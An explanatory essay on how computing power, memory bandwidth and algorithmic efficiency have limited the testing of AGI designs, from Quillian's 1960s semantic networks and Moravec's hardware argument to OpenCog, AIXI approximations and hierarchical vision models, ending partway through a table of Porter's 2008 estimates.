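# Computing power, algorithmic efficiency and which designs for artificial general intelligence can be tested

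## What it means for computing power to limit a design

Computing power, or compute, is the operations, memory and data movement that a computer provides for running or training a system. It limits artificial intelligence research when someone can describe a design but cannot test whether it works because the available machines are too slow or too small. A design here means a system's architecture, which consists of its parts, how they connect and how they learn. Researchers have disagreed for decades about how often compute has limited their work, and about whether they needed faster machines or better ideas. Much of the disagreement concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), where a system has to handle many kinds of problem and the designs tend to be large.

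In *Artificial general intelligence*, a collection of papers by researchers who took up the name AGI in the 2000s, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) used the term for work aimed explicitly at engineering general intelligence in the short term. In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, they contrasted this with "narrow AI", meaning programs that play chess or diagnose disease and can do nothing else. An AGI, which none of these researchers claimed to have built, would solve varied problems in varied domains, direct its own activity and learn from experience. Wang and Goertzel, in their *Introduction* to a later volume, added that it should generalise broadly to fundamentally new areas.

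The 2007 book also contains an extreme example of a design limited by computing power. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical specification of an agent that, as Pennachin and Goertzel describe it, can solve any problem at least as effectively as any system with finite computing power, but AIXI itself assumes infinite computing power. Hutter's finite variant, AIXItl, considers only programs up to a chosen length and running time, but it has to search all of them. There are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits, and a machine that checked 10^15 of them a second would need about 40 million years.

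Pei Wang, another contributor, assumed the opposite in his definition of intelligence. For him, an intelligent system has limited speed and storage, and its tasks can arrive at any moment with deadlines. AIXI is not intelligent by that definition, which Pennachin and Goertzel found unintuitive. They proposed a separate notion, "efficient intelligence", for intelligence under severely limited resources. A program that scores 500 on an imagined machine IQ test using 5,000 computers would have more intelligence than one that scores 100 on a single computer, but less "efficient intelligence".

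### Arithmetic and memory

The usual unit of computational work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the amount of work to a stock and the speed to a flow. A machine that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) completes about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

Fast arithmetic is useful only if the machine can also hold the data and deliver it in time. Reddi (2026), in *MLSYSIM*, gives the example of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that performs at most 989 trillion FLOP/s, running a language model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. At two bytes each, the parameters fill about 140 gigabytes. The chip's memory holds only 80, so the model does not fit, however fast the chip is.

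Splitting the model across two chips solves that, but its speed then depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a machine can move between memory and processor each second. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), the chips must read every parameter. Each chip reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so the pair takes about 21 milliseconds per token and produces about 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic, roughly two operations per parameter, would take the same chips only 0.07 milliseconds at full speed. Doubling the chips' FLOP/s without increasing their bandwidth would therefore make the model almost no faster. Serving many users at once increases total output, since one pass through the parameters can produce a token for each of them.

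Under Reddi's rule for such cases, a step takes as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its memory reads. The arithmetic time is the number of operations divided by arithmetic speed, and the read time is the number of bytes read divided by bandwidth. Relaxing any constraint other than the slower one doesn't make the step faster. On an H100 the two times are equal at about 295 operations per byte read, so a design that does less arithmetic per byte is limited by memory bandwidth.

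FLOP counts alone don't always predict how long a model takes to run. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) timed two language models of largely the same configuration, BERT-Base and GPT-2, on an Intel processor. Both needed similar numbers of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because it generates its output one token at a time and has to read from memory again for each one.

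Latency, the delay before a single read returns, is another limit. It matters most for designs that follow links through a large network of stored concepts, because each read must finish before the program has the address for the next one. If each read takes 100 nanoseconds, a chain of a billion reads takes 100 seconds, however fast the processor can multiply. Machines can hide some of this delay by running many independent reads at once, but the reads in a single chain cannot overlap. Reading scattered addresses in this way is called random access, and it is much slower than reading memory in order.

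Hardware has improved much more on some of these limits than on others. According to Gholami and colleagues, over about twenty years peak arithmetic speed in server hardware grew 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 30-fold. Latency was even harder to improve than bandwidth. The gap is still widening. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that from Nvidia's A100 chip to its B200, arithmetic speed grew about sevenfold and bandwidth about fourfold. Groq and Cerebras instead keep data in fast memory on the chip itself, which greatly raises bandwidth but leaves less room, so one model may need many chips. On ordinary hardware, though, an architecture built on dense arithmetic has gained far more over those two decades than one built on scattered reads, so a single figure for how much faster computers became does not accurately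 describe either.

### The cost of running, training and searching

Training the system in this example takes far more computation than running it. Reddi gives the standard approximation for language models, which is about six operations per parameter for each token of training text and two per parameter for each token when the model runs. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that means 1.4 trillion tokens and about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. This would take one H100 47 years at 40% of its peak, or a thousand of them 17 days at the same efficiency.

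Training a model also takes more memory than running it. The usual method stores each parameter along with a correction, a high-precision copy and two running averages, which together take around 16 bytes. For a model with about 70 billion parameters, that comes to 1.1 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of fourteen H100s, not counting working data. A laboratory may therefore be able to run a model that it could not have trained.

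The ratio of the computation needed to train a system to the computation needed to run it for a year varies with the kind of system, which makes it hard to guess for an architecture nobody has built. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), an essay on what a human-level system would need, compares the ratio for people and AI systems. Raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the brain computation of one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky's estimate of the same ratio for AI systems is "several hundred million". The essay offers no firm explanation for the difference, remarking only that different algorithms are different. Other designs rely on human labor instead of training. Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down common sense in formal logic, paid trained staff to type in the knowledge that a learning system would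 have had to extract from data.

Developers must also pay to find a version of a design that works. Gholami and colleagues note that training methods need much tuning of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and that this often takes hundreds of attempts. They conclude that the published cost of a training run is only a lower bound on what its developers spent. For an unfamiliar architecture, tuning may be the most important cost, because a team that can afford only one run cannot tell whether a failure came from the design or the settings.

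### What counts as a test

How much compute a test needs depends on what its designers want to learn. A toy demonstration checks that a mechanism works on a problem small enough to handle. Jürgen Schmidhuber's OOPS, which runs all possible programs in turn a step at a time and favours the promising ones, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Pennachin and Goertzel thought this was no small achievement for a method descended from abstract theory, but that getting from toy examples to human-scale intelligence remained "a huge task" for OOPS and its rivals.

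A test at useful scale gives the system a problem of the size people care about, with all the knowledge or data that goes with it, and sets no time limit. A test in real time adds a deadline. In chess, for example, a program that relies on brute force and known rules of thumb has to examine 200 million positions a second to beat a world champion, according to *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007). On a machine a thousand times slower, the same program would find the same moves, but a move that took three minutes would take 50 hours, so it would lose every timed game. Robots and conversational systems also face deadlines, usually shorter ones.

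A design may also fail to run in real time because of how it was implemented, rather than because the idea itself needs more computing power. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 generally ran at 3 megahertz, yet a programmer who tried to reproduce it exactly in software struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. Less exact copies had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, with occasional patches and small visual errors. Anyone who had tried only the exact version on a 1990s PC would have concluded that the PC was too slow for the games.

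### A budget of trials

A simple formula connects these costs to the pace of research:

**trials per year = operations per second × seconds in a year ÷ operations per trial**

A trial of 10^15 operations on a machine that performs 10^9 a second takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. The machine can run about 31 such trials a year, and a mistake that shows up only in the final result wastes nearly 12 days.

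| Change | Operations per second | Operations per trial | Time per trial | Trials per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^9 | 10^15 | 11.6 days | about 31 |
| Algorithm ten times better | 10^9 | 10^14 | 28 hours | about 315 |
| Machine a thousand times faster | 10^12 | 10^15 | 17 minutes | about 31,500 |
| Both | 10^12 | 10^14 | 100 seconds | about 315,000 |

The better algorithm in the second row is a gain in algorithmic efficiency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines this as performance per FLOP, as distinct from the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Researchers often express such a gain as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed to match an old one. In the formula, a factor of ten has the same effect whether it comes from the program or the machine. In practice, a faster machine speeds up many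 designs, while a better algorithm may help only the design it was written for.

The formula should use the speed a program actually reaches. According to Reddi, most naive implementations reach only 30% of a chip's peak, which would cut the 31 trials to nine. For a design that spends its time on scattered reads, the formula should use reads per second instead of operations per second. The trial also has to fit in memory.

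The size of a trial makes an even larger difference. A toy problem that needs 10^9 operations takes the slow machine one second. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A run of that size would take the slow machine about three billion years.

### Missing hardware or missing knowledge

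Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get access to faster computers. On this view, many AI projects of earlier decades failed because their computers were too slow, and researchers could not see how well a good design worked until they had enough computing power to run it.

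The opposite view is that nobody knew what to program. McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, said in 2007 that, in his opinion, the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". When a program needed a lot of computation to match a person, as in chess, he took this as proof that its designers did not understand the mechanisms needed to do the task efficiently.

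In terms of the trial budget, Moravec meant operations per second and McCarthy meant operations per trial. AIXI makes the two harder to separate, because anyone with unlimited hardware would already know a program to run. The knowledge McCarthy found missing must therefore be knowledge of a program that limited hardware can run. Pennachin and Goertzel similarly concluded that if intelligence means maximising some function of a system's behaviour, creating AGI is basically a problem of efficiency in space and time. But people find efficient programs partly by running inefficient ones and seeing what goes wrong, which also takes hardware. The available hardware also influences which ideas a team keeps. Pennachin and Goertzel report that as they developed Novamente, the AGI system that the open-source OpenCog project later grew out of, they increasingly set aside methods modelled on the human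 brain and mind in favour of ones that ran more efficiently on their computers.

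## How small machines shaped early AI and AGI projects

In the 1960s, small computer memories limited how many words a program could store. Quillian (1966), in *Semantic Memory*, described a program that stored the meanings of English words as a network. Each word had a node linked to the words in its dictionary definition, which were linked to their own definitions in turn. To compare two words, the program searched outward from both, alternating between them. It marked each node it reached with the starting word and the node it had just come from. When it reached a node already marked from the other word, it had found something the two meanings shared, and it could follow the marks back to both words. For example, the searches from "cry" and "comfort" met at "sad". A separate routine then produced rough English sentences saying that crying makes a sad sound and comforting can make something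 less sad. This search was an early form of spreading activation, in which an active node in a network of concepts activates the nodes linked to it.

A larger network gives the method more paths to search and more pairs of words to compare. Quillian estimated that if every word in every definition had its own definition, each node would lead to at least three others, and more than 88,000 paths of up to ten nodes would start from a single word. A vocabulary of 850 words would give 360,000 pairs to compare. But 850 definitions would not fit in the core memory of computers at the time. The networks he ran covered at most twenty words, with no more than 50 or 60 definitions among them, and used about 5,000 memory cells. At that rate, 850 words would have needed over 200,000 cells. Almost all 850 definitions were eventually ready in the right format, but he had not yet run them.

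With so few words, most branches of a search soon stopped at a word that had no definition. The program still almost always found a connection, which surprised Quillian. But the hardware did prevent him from finding out how well his way of searching would work in a large network. For example, he had added a shortcut for when two searches met at a preposition such as "for". The program immediately examined the words around it instead of waiting for their usual turn. Quillian wrote that he could not yet judge the shortcut, because any benefit would show up only once the memory was relatively large.

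Another team had the same trouble with its own linked dictionary, according to a passage in HOPL's *Quilian semantic network*, an entry in an online history of programming languages. The team chose the language Lisp, which made complicated data structures easy to build but for most uses could work only in core memory. This limited the dictionary to two or three hundred words.

Quillian's program had another problem that more memory would not have solved. He had first wanted it to understand sentences so that it could read new definitions and add them to its own network. After two years he concluded that this was much too difficult with the knowledge of the time, and a trained person had to translate each definition into the network's format by hand. He also had seven sentences, adapted from a dictionary of simplified English, analysed by what was probably the best automatic parser then working.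 It found 1,066 possible grammatical structures for one of them. Even with enough memory to hold them all, the program would have needed a way to choose the right one.

Three years later, in *The Teachable Language Comprehender* (1969), Quillian returned to the problem of reading. He planned to give a new program about 20 children's books on firemen, with a human teacher supplying whatever facts it lacked, and hoped that it would need less help with each book. By 1969 the program worked only on certain isolated phrases and sentences, such as "lawyer's client". Quillian had not seriously tried to fill it with knowledge because almost all the effort had gone into writing the program, so the immediate shortage this time was of programmers' time.

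### Thirty years at one million instructions per second

Moravec argued that slow machines held back most of the field, and for much longer. By his count, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to individual AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second). In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. Later their funding shrank or was split among more groups, so they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

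| Period | Typical machine for AI research | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

After 1990, researchers had no cheaper class of machine worth moving to, and the computing power available to each program roughly doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998. If one instruction counts as one operation, a trial of 10^15 operations would take almost 32 years at 1 MIPS and about 23 days at 500 MIPS.

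Speed also affected what kind of program researchers wrote. According to Moravec, the best results at 1 MIPS came from programs hand-tuned to get the most out of every instruction. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh its input against many hypotheses, and it had so many settings that a learning procedure adjusted them better than a programmer could. Software for reading printed text changed in this way. At the end of the 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, good programs relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters and learned very little. Once machines passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. If Moravec is right, slow machines gave hand-written knowledge an advantage over learning for about thirty years.

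Chess was an exception because computer companies lent their best machines to it for the publicity. Over forty years, chess programs went from very poor play to beating the world champion. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on the essay in 1998, doubted that cases like chess supported Moravec's argument. Progress in chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had followed processor speed, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought speed was the main limit there. They had chosen problems where they thought the limit was the knowledge built into a program, and if they were right, faster machines would not have helped them much. Hanson also asked whose computer mattered. If it was the typical researcher's, the field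 could have sped up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing the rest. If it was the best machine available to anyone, Moravec had to show how fast that machine was, and Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, large parallel computers, before 1990.

During a sabbatical in 1992, Moravec tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long waiting for data from one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, and his desktop workstation already gave him 20. He accepted that moving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have given them a hundred times as much computing power, but he thought this was worth only about seven years of progress and that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. He added that McCarthy and others hadn't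 thought more power was necessary, and that generations of their students had picked up this attitude.

His answer to the point about knowledge was weaker. He said that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. In saying so he partly conceded Hanson's objection, because a faster processor doesn't come with that knowledge. It does make learning from examples more practical, though, and the history of text-reading software suggests that this can matter a great deal.

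### Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog

Ben Goertzel's AGI projects began just as computers for AI research were getting faster again. The first, Webmind, started in the late 1990s, and the company behind it ran out of money in 2001. Novamente and then OpenCog followed. Lack of money is the simplest explanation for the end of Webmind, though a richer company could also have bought more machines. The effect of limited computing power on design is clearer in Novamente, since Goertzel and Pennachin reported giving up brain-like methods for ones that ran better on their computers.

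The AtomSpace was at the centre of Novamente and OpenCog. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes it as a network of nodes and links. It was meant to let very different methods store knowledge in one place and use each other's results. The developer Linas Vepstas designed a pattern matcher for OpenCog's AtomSpace that found the parts of the network fitting a description and could transform them as it went.

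The AtomSpace mostly needed memory and fast access to scattered addresses, and fast access becomes harder once the network is too big for one machine. Suppose that following a link takes 100 nanoseconds in local memory and 100 microseconds when the next node is on another computer. A chain of 100 links takes 10 microseconds if everything is local, but about 110 microseconds if just one link leads to another machine. Adding machines therefore makes room for more knowledge but can slow down reasoning over it, unless the developers find a way to keep related knowledge together.

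MOSES, OpenCog's program learner, used computing power differently. It produced many small programs, scored each one on training examples, and made new candidates by varying the best. The total number of operations is the number of candidates times the number of examples times the operations in each run. A million candidates, 10,000 examples and 100 operations per run come to 10^12 operations, which take about 17 minutes on a machine that performs 10^9 a second. That is practical, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so a search that works for short programs may take far too long for somewhat longer ones.

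The vision system, DeSTIN, could recognise handwritten digits. Its nodes were arranged in layers. The lowest layer processed small patches of an image, and each higher layer detected patterns in the output of the layer below. Doubling the width and height of the image quadruples the number of patches in the bottom layer, and input from a video camera would require repeating all this work for every frame.

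The project's 2011 roadmap planned for a series of developmental stages leading to full human-level AGI in 2019 to 2021. Goertzel did not then see hardware as the main difficulty, judging by what he had written a few years earlier. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (Goertzel, 2007), written after he gave a talk at Google, he acknowledged that the company had far more money and computers than he did, and that such resources would be nice to have. But he called AGI "a deep conceptual problem" that had more to do with understanding cognition than with good code and masses of data, and he thought Google's culture was wrong for it. He planned to start Novamente on experience from virtual worlds such as Second Life and to feed it Wikipedia and other text later. The general-purpose language models that companies built in the following decade owed much more to the approach he had doubted,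 which relied on good code and masses of data.

By 2012 he was giving more weight to practical obstacles. He listed three reasons why AGI did not yet exist: weak hardware, little funding and the difficulty of integrating the parts of a system.

### The argument over OpenCog in 2019

In January 2019, at the start of the period the roadmap had set for human-level AGI, Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, posted an assessment of OpenCog to a mailing list for AGI researchers. He had asked Vepstas about the project's future. Vepstas had answered that anyone can be an amateur astronomer with a pair of binoculars, but important discoveries take expensive equipment like the Hubble telescope. On this view, OpenCog's developers had been attempting important discoveries with inadequate equipment.

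Mahoney agreed that hardware had held back two of the components, DeSTIN and MOSES, which he wrote had never run on machines powerful enough to solve more than toy problems. He had different complaints about the rest. The AtomSpace scaled poorly across distributed systems, and the developers had never integrated it with the other parts. RelEx, the language component, used hand-written rules that broke easily, had trouble with ambiguous sentences, and could not learn effectively from raw text. He added that there was no knowledge base and that investors and developers had lost interest. Vepstas praised the post and replied that he and Mahoney seemed to agree.

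Goertzel answered in February. He accepted that OpenCog had received less funding and progressed more slowly than he had hoped, but he still considered its basic architecture sound, and developers at his company SingularityNET were working to scale it up. He compared OpenCog with neural networks, whose inventors had also been disappointed in the 1960s and early 1970s. Neural networks eventually succeeded after the money and the right hardware came. That success looks inevitable in hindsight, but it had seemed far off when he taught the subject in the 1990s. He also thought that Mahoney exaggerated the value of huge amounts of hardware and underplayed what better algorithms could do.

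The later success of neural networks shows that a poor record on small machines does not refute a design. It gives much less reason to expect OpenCog to succeed, because many other unsuccessful designs from the same decades never recovered. Hardware also improved far more for the dense arithmetic of neural networks than for the scattered memory reads of OpenCog's AtomSpace, so neural networks had much more to gain from waiting for better machines.

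The explanations also differ from one component to the next. Weak hardware may have held back DeSTIN and MOSES, but if nobody ran them on a much larger machine, nobody knows how they would have performed on one. Adding machines helped the AtomSpace too little, which is as much an engineering problem as a budget problem. RelEx needed a method for learning from text, as Quillian's programs had fifty years earlier. Without such a method, OpenCog could not have used a larger computer to acquire much more knowledge, and people would still have had to supply most of it.

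Accounts from two developers suggest that OpenCog also had organisational problems. A programmer who blogs as QuantumG worked on the project for part of 2008 and left over what he saw as a lack of engineering competence and leadership, along with a few personality clashes. He still thought Goertzel's underlying ideas were sound. In a comment on the same post, a developer who was still with the project attributed its slow progress to a lack of resources, but agreed that it had no clear engineering lead. Its programmers had their own ideas about how to write software and mostly worked on separate components. Many years later, Mahoney wrote that nobody had integrated those components, and this way of working looks like a fairly direct cause. Both accounts are recollections, and one comes from someone who left unhappy, so they don't settle how much leadership mattered compared with money.

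### What ordinary machines can do with program search

Other people's results with program search offer one way to check the hardware explanation for a system like MOSES. AIXI is the extreme case of program search. It considers every possible program, so researchers can only test approximations of it.

Joel Veness and colleagues published the best-known approximation of AIXI around 2010. It replaces AIXI's set of all programs with a much smaller set of models, each of which predicts the next observation from a limited stretch of recent history. An efficient algorithm averages over all these models in computing time that grows only in proportion to the length of that stretch. To choose an action, the agent samples possible futures instead of working through every one. They tested it on small games, including tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees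 only part of its surroundings. The agent learned to play from experience, without being given the rules.

These results are better evidence about the approximation than about AIXI itself. AIXI is general because it considers all programs, but the approximation leaves out nearly all of them to make the computation feasible. A larger computer would allow a longer history and more sampled futures, but the agent still could not learn a pattern that none of its models can express.

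*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a more recent system that is closer to MOSES. AlexNot uses evolutionary search, guided by built-in pattern matchers, to find programs that compress its data well. It has no neural network. Case and Danger report that it solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from a few examples, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. They say this is comparable to the top three scores of 2025 on the private puzzles, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost.

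A modern processor core performs roughly 10^11 operations in thirty seconds. A 1 MIPS computer would have needed more than a day for each puzzle, so the experiment would have been very slow in Quillian's time or at any point before 1990. OpenCog's developers could have run it on an ordinary desktop in 2011, perhaps in a few minutes per puzzle. For problems of this size, they lacked the right search method and built-in knowledge, and a faster machine would only have saved them time.

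These results don't show that hardware never mattered for MOSES. The puzzles are small, most of them remained unsolved, and a score on public puzzles may overstate the ability of a system whose developers could study them. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with a neural system that had won the previous year's contest, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They say they don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI.

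### OpenCog Hyperon

Goertzel and his colleagues responded to OpenCog's problems by redesigning it. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) lists greater scalability, greater usability and deeper use of recent mathematics among the motives for the new version, OpenCog Hyperon. Part of the community continued to use the old system, renamed "OpenCog Classic", for practical work. In 2024 OpenCog still described the AtomSpace as active, stable and supported, with software for networking and for storing its data on disk. Although the project was short of people, the same description lists "side quests" in robotics, finance, genomics and chatbots.

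Hyperon keeps the AtomSpace and adds a programming language called MeTTa. A MeTTa program is part of the network, so a program can search, change and write other programs with the same operations that it uses on facts. Hyperon's developers designed one version of the AtomSpace to run in the memory of a single machine and another to spread across several. *OpenCog Hyperon* explains that neither uses an existing graph database for storage, because the links in the AtomSpace have a richer structure than those databases are built for. The distributed version addresses Mahoney's complaint, but it still has to deal with the same delays between machines, which a new language does not remove.

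Goertzel remains confident in the general approach. In the AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026), he said that serious AGI researchers understand that scaling language models will not lead to full human-level AGI, and that major breakthroughs may come soon. But published measurements of Hyperon at large scale are hard to find. The most useful one would be a fairly simple test that runs the same reasoning task on larger and larger networks, spread over more and more machines, and records the time taken at each size. OpenCog Classic reportedly did badly at this, and a good result would be the first real evidence that Hyperon can use the larger computers its predecessor never had.

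## The cost of matching patterns at many levels in real time

A dog can appear in an image near or far, on the left or right, or half hidden behind a chair. A program that compared each image with whole stored pictures would need a picture for every case. Hierarchical pattern matching avoids this by recognising things in levels, as OpenCog's vision system DeSTIN did. It combines edges into corners and curves, those into eyes and paws, and those into a dog. Some AGI researchers of the 2000s thought the same scheme, extended to words, actions and abstract ideas, could support much of human thought. They also thought it would take far more hardware than they had, because the system would have to match its input against all those patterns fast enough to keep up with events.

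### A model with ten million units

Ed Porter, who argued for large hardware on a mailing list for AGI researchers, often cited a vision model that Thomas Serre and Tomaso Poggio developed at MIT. In *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization*, Serre, Oliva and Poggio (2007) tested a version with about ten million units. Its input is a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, and the layers above alternate between two kinds of unit.

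A "simple" unit detects one pattern. It holds a list of weights, w, and compares them with its inputs, x, from the layer below. Its response is

**y = exp(−Σ(w − x)² / 2σ²)**

The response is 1 when the inputs match the weights exactly and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows, at a rate that depends on σ. A "complex" unit takes its inputs from simple units that match the same pattern at slightly different positions and sizes, and passes on the largest value, so it keeps responding when the pattern moves or changes size slightly.

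The lowest simple units respond to bars and edges in four orientations. Each unit in the next simple layer combines about ten inputs into something like a corner or a piece of contour. Serre (2006), in the thesis that describes the model at length, gives this layer about 1,000 different patterns, repeated across the image and at eight scales. Units higher up, and some units on a route that skips a level, combine about 100 inputs each.

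Learning takes little computation in this model. To learn a new pattern in the middle layers, the program picks a random place in a natural image and copies the activity there into a unit's weights. Learning a thousand patterns takes a thousand unlabelled images. Only the top of the hierarchy needs labelled examples of the task.

Serre and his colleagues compared the model with 24 people on 1,200 images, half of which contained an animal. Each image appeared for 20 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 30 and then a patch of visual noise meant to interrupt later processing in the brain. People were right about 80% of the time and the model 82%, and both tended to make mistakes on the same images. When the noise came later or not at all, people did somewhat better than the model.

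### Counting operations and memory

The cost of such a hierarchy follows from its size:

**operations per second = sum over levels of (nodes × inputs per node × updates per second)**

**memory = sum over levels of (nodes × inputs per node × bytes per link)**

With ten million units and 10 to 100 inputs each, one image takes 10^8 to 10^9 comparisons between an input and a weight. Each comparison takes about three operations (subtract, square and add), so video at 30 frames a second would take roughly 10^10 to 10^11 operations a second. Some filters in the lowest layer cover hundreds of pixels, which raises the total somewhat.

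A good desktop processor of 2008 peaked at several tens of billions of operations a second and usually delivered much less, so the model was too slow for live video, but not hopelessly so. Poggio, Knoblich and Mutch (2010), in *CNS*, offered a software framework for running models of this kind on graphics chips, because they needed so much computation. Chikkerur and Poggio (2011), in *Approximations in the HMAX Model*, still called the model "computationally bound", with limited engineering applications, and proposed approximations to reduce the computation it needed. Around the same time, a simpler relative of the model ran on a graphics chip fast enough for real-time use. The peak speed of an H100 is about ten thousand times the higher estimate.

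The memory formula gives 4 gigabytes if every unit has 100 inputs and each weight takes four bytes. But most of the ten million units are copies of one another at different places in the image, and a program can store their weights once. The top of the hierarchy relies on about 6,000 different features, and even with 100 inputs each, their weights would fit in 2.4 megabytes. Sharing weights doesn't reduce the number of operations, because the program still has to make the comparison at every position. Matt Mahoney, who also wrote the 2019 assessment of OpenCog, said in 2008 that the brain has to repeat nearly identical filters across the whole field of view, while a machine can slide one small filter over the image.

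Sharing saves much less memory for general knowledge. A network needs to store the fact that Paris is in France only once, so there are no copies to combine, and each new fact adds to the memory required.

The model's size is hard to compare with that of the visual cortex. According to a lecture by Poggio, in *iTheory*, the four main areas along this route have about 200, 200, 50 and 100 million neurons. That is 550 million in total, or 55 times the model's ten million units. But Serre suggests that one unit may correspond to a group of interchangeable neurons, and groups in the cortex may have around 100 members. The model's units would then correspond to a billion neurons, more than those areas contain.

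### Feedback and context

The Serre and Poggio model only passes signals upwards. It covers roughly the first 150 milliseconds of vision, before eye movements and signals from higher areas have much effect. Its accuracy fell significantly on cluttered images. Serre also tried a simple extension in which higher levels directed processing to a "spotlight of attention" around the animal, and it did significantly better on images with small, distant animals.

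Feedback helps because a local pattern is often ambiguous. A smudged letter may look equally like an "a" and an "o" until a higher level recognises the rest of the word. The word detector must then send its result down to the letter detectors, which must recompute theirs. Context from elsewhere helps in a similar way. A bark, for example, makes it more likely that a brown shape behind a chair is a dog.

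Feedback and context both add terms to the cost formula. Suppose, for illustration, that each node has 100 inputs from below, 100 from above as feedback, and 200 that supply context from other senses, recent events and neighbouring objects. Each round of updates then takes four times as much computation as a single upward pass. If the network needs five rounds to settle on an interpretation, each image takes 20 times as much. Nobody knows how many rounds a general system would need, which is a large part of why estimates for such systems vary so much.

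Context also changes how a program uses memory. An upward pass visits the same nodes in the same order for every image, so a programmer can store their weights in that order. Context links lead to whichever nodes are relevant, and these may be anywhere in memory.

### Porter and the small hardware mindset

In October 2007 Mahoney pointed out on the list that estimates of human memory differed by up to a factor of a million. The estimate from cognitive models was about 10^9 bits, but the brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. He added that the numbers were so uncertain that there might be no gap at all.

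Porter (EWP, 2007) blamed the lower figure on a "small hardware mindset". He argued that researchers who could only build models that fitted into very small memories would naturally come to favour grossly simplified representations of the world. He had assumed for 37 years that human-level knowledge would take about 10^13 to 10^15 bits.

He estimated that each node or link takes about 1,000 bits, including its indexes and current state, so 10^9 bits hold only about a million of them. He recalled that the Serre model had several million pattern nodes for part of vision alone, with nothing for sound, language, movement or planning. This is a weak example, because most of those nodes share their weights, and the distinct patterns would fit into 10^9 bits many times over. The argument is stronger for kinds of knowledge in which the same patterns aren't repeated across many nodes.

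Later language models with broad knowledge provide a rough check on these estimates. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 1.1 × 10^12 bits at two bytes per parameter. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, which take 8 × 10^12 bits at one byte each. Both sizes are more than a thousand times larger than 10^9 bits and close to the bottom of Porter's range. However, parameters are not the nodes and links that Porter had in mind, and smaller models also contain a great deal of knowledge.

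### What $850,000 could buy in 2008

The following June, Porter (2008), in *What Sort of Hardware $33K and $850K Buys Today*, worked out what hardware a moderately funded AGI project could afford. About $33,000 would buy a server with 16 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. A system of 24 servers with a fast network would cost roughly $850,000 and have 3 terabytes of memory. He warned that some of his performance estimates might be two to five times too high.

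He compared the larger system with the cortex of a rat. An area of 6 square centimetres with 10^5 neurons per square millimetre contains 6 × 10^7 neurons, and with 10^4 synapses each there are 6 × 10^11 synapses. Three terabytes allow five bytes, or 40 bits, per synapse. That is just about enough, since identifying one of 60 million neurons takes 26 bits, which leaves 14 for the strength of the connection.

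Speed was a bigger problem. If each neuron fires once a second on average, the system has to update 6 × 10^11 synapses a second. Porter assumed that each of a server's 16 memory channels could make 20 million scattered accesses a second and that each update needs two, a read and a write. At that rate, the whole system could make about 3.8 billion updates a second.

Mahoney had suggested treating the network as a matrix, a table of numbers with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node. To spread activation, the program multiplies each entry in a row by the activity of its sending node and adds up the results. It can read the entries in the order they are stored in memory. Porter estimated a rate of 192 billion entries a second, at two bytes each.

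| How the system reads memory | Updates or entries per second | Time for one pass over 6 × 10^11 synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered addresses, with a read and a write | 3.8 billion | 158 seconds |
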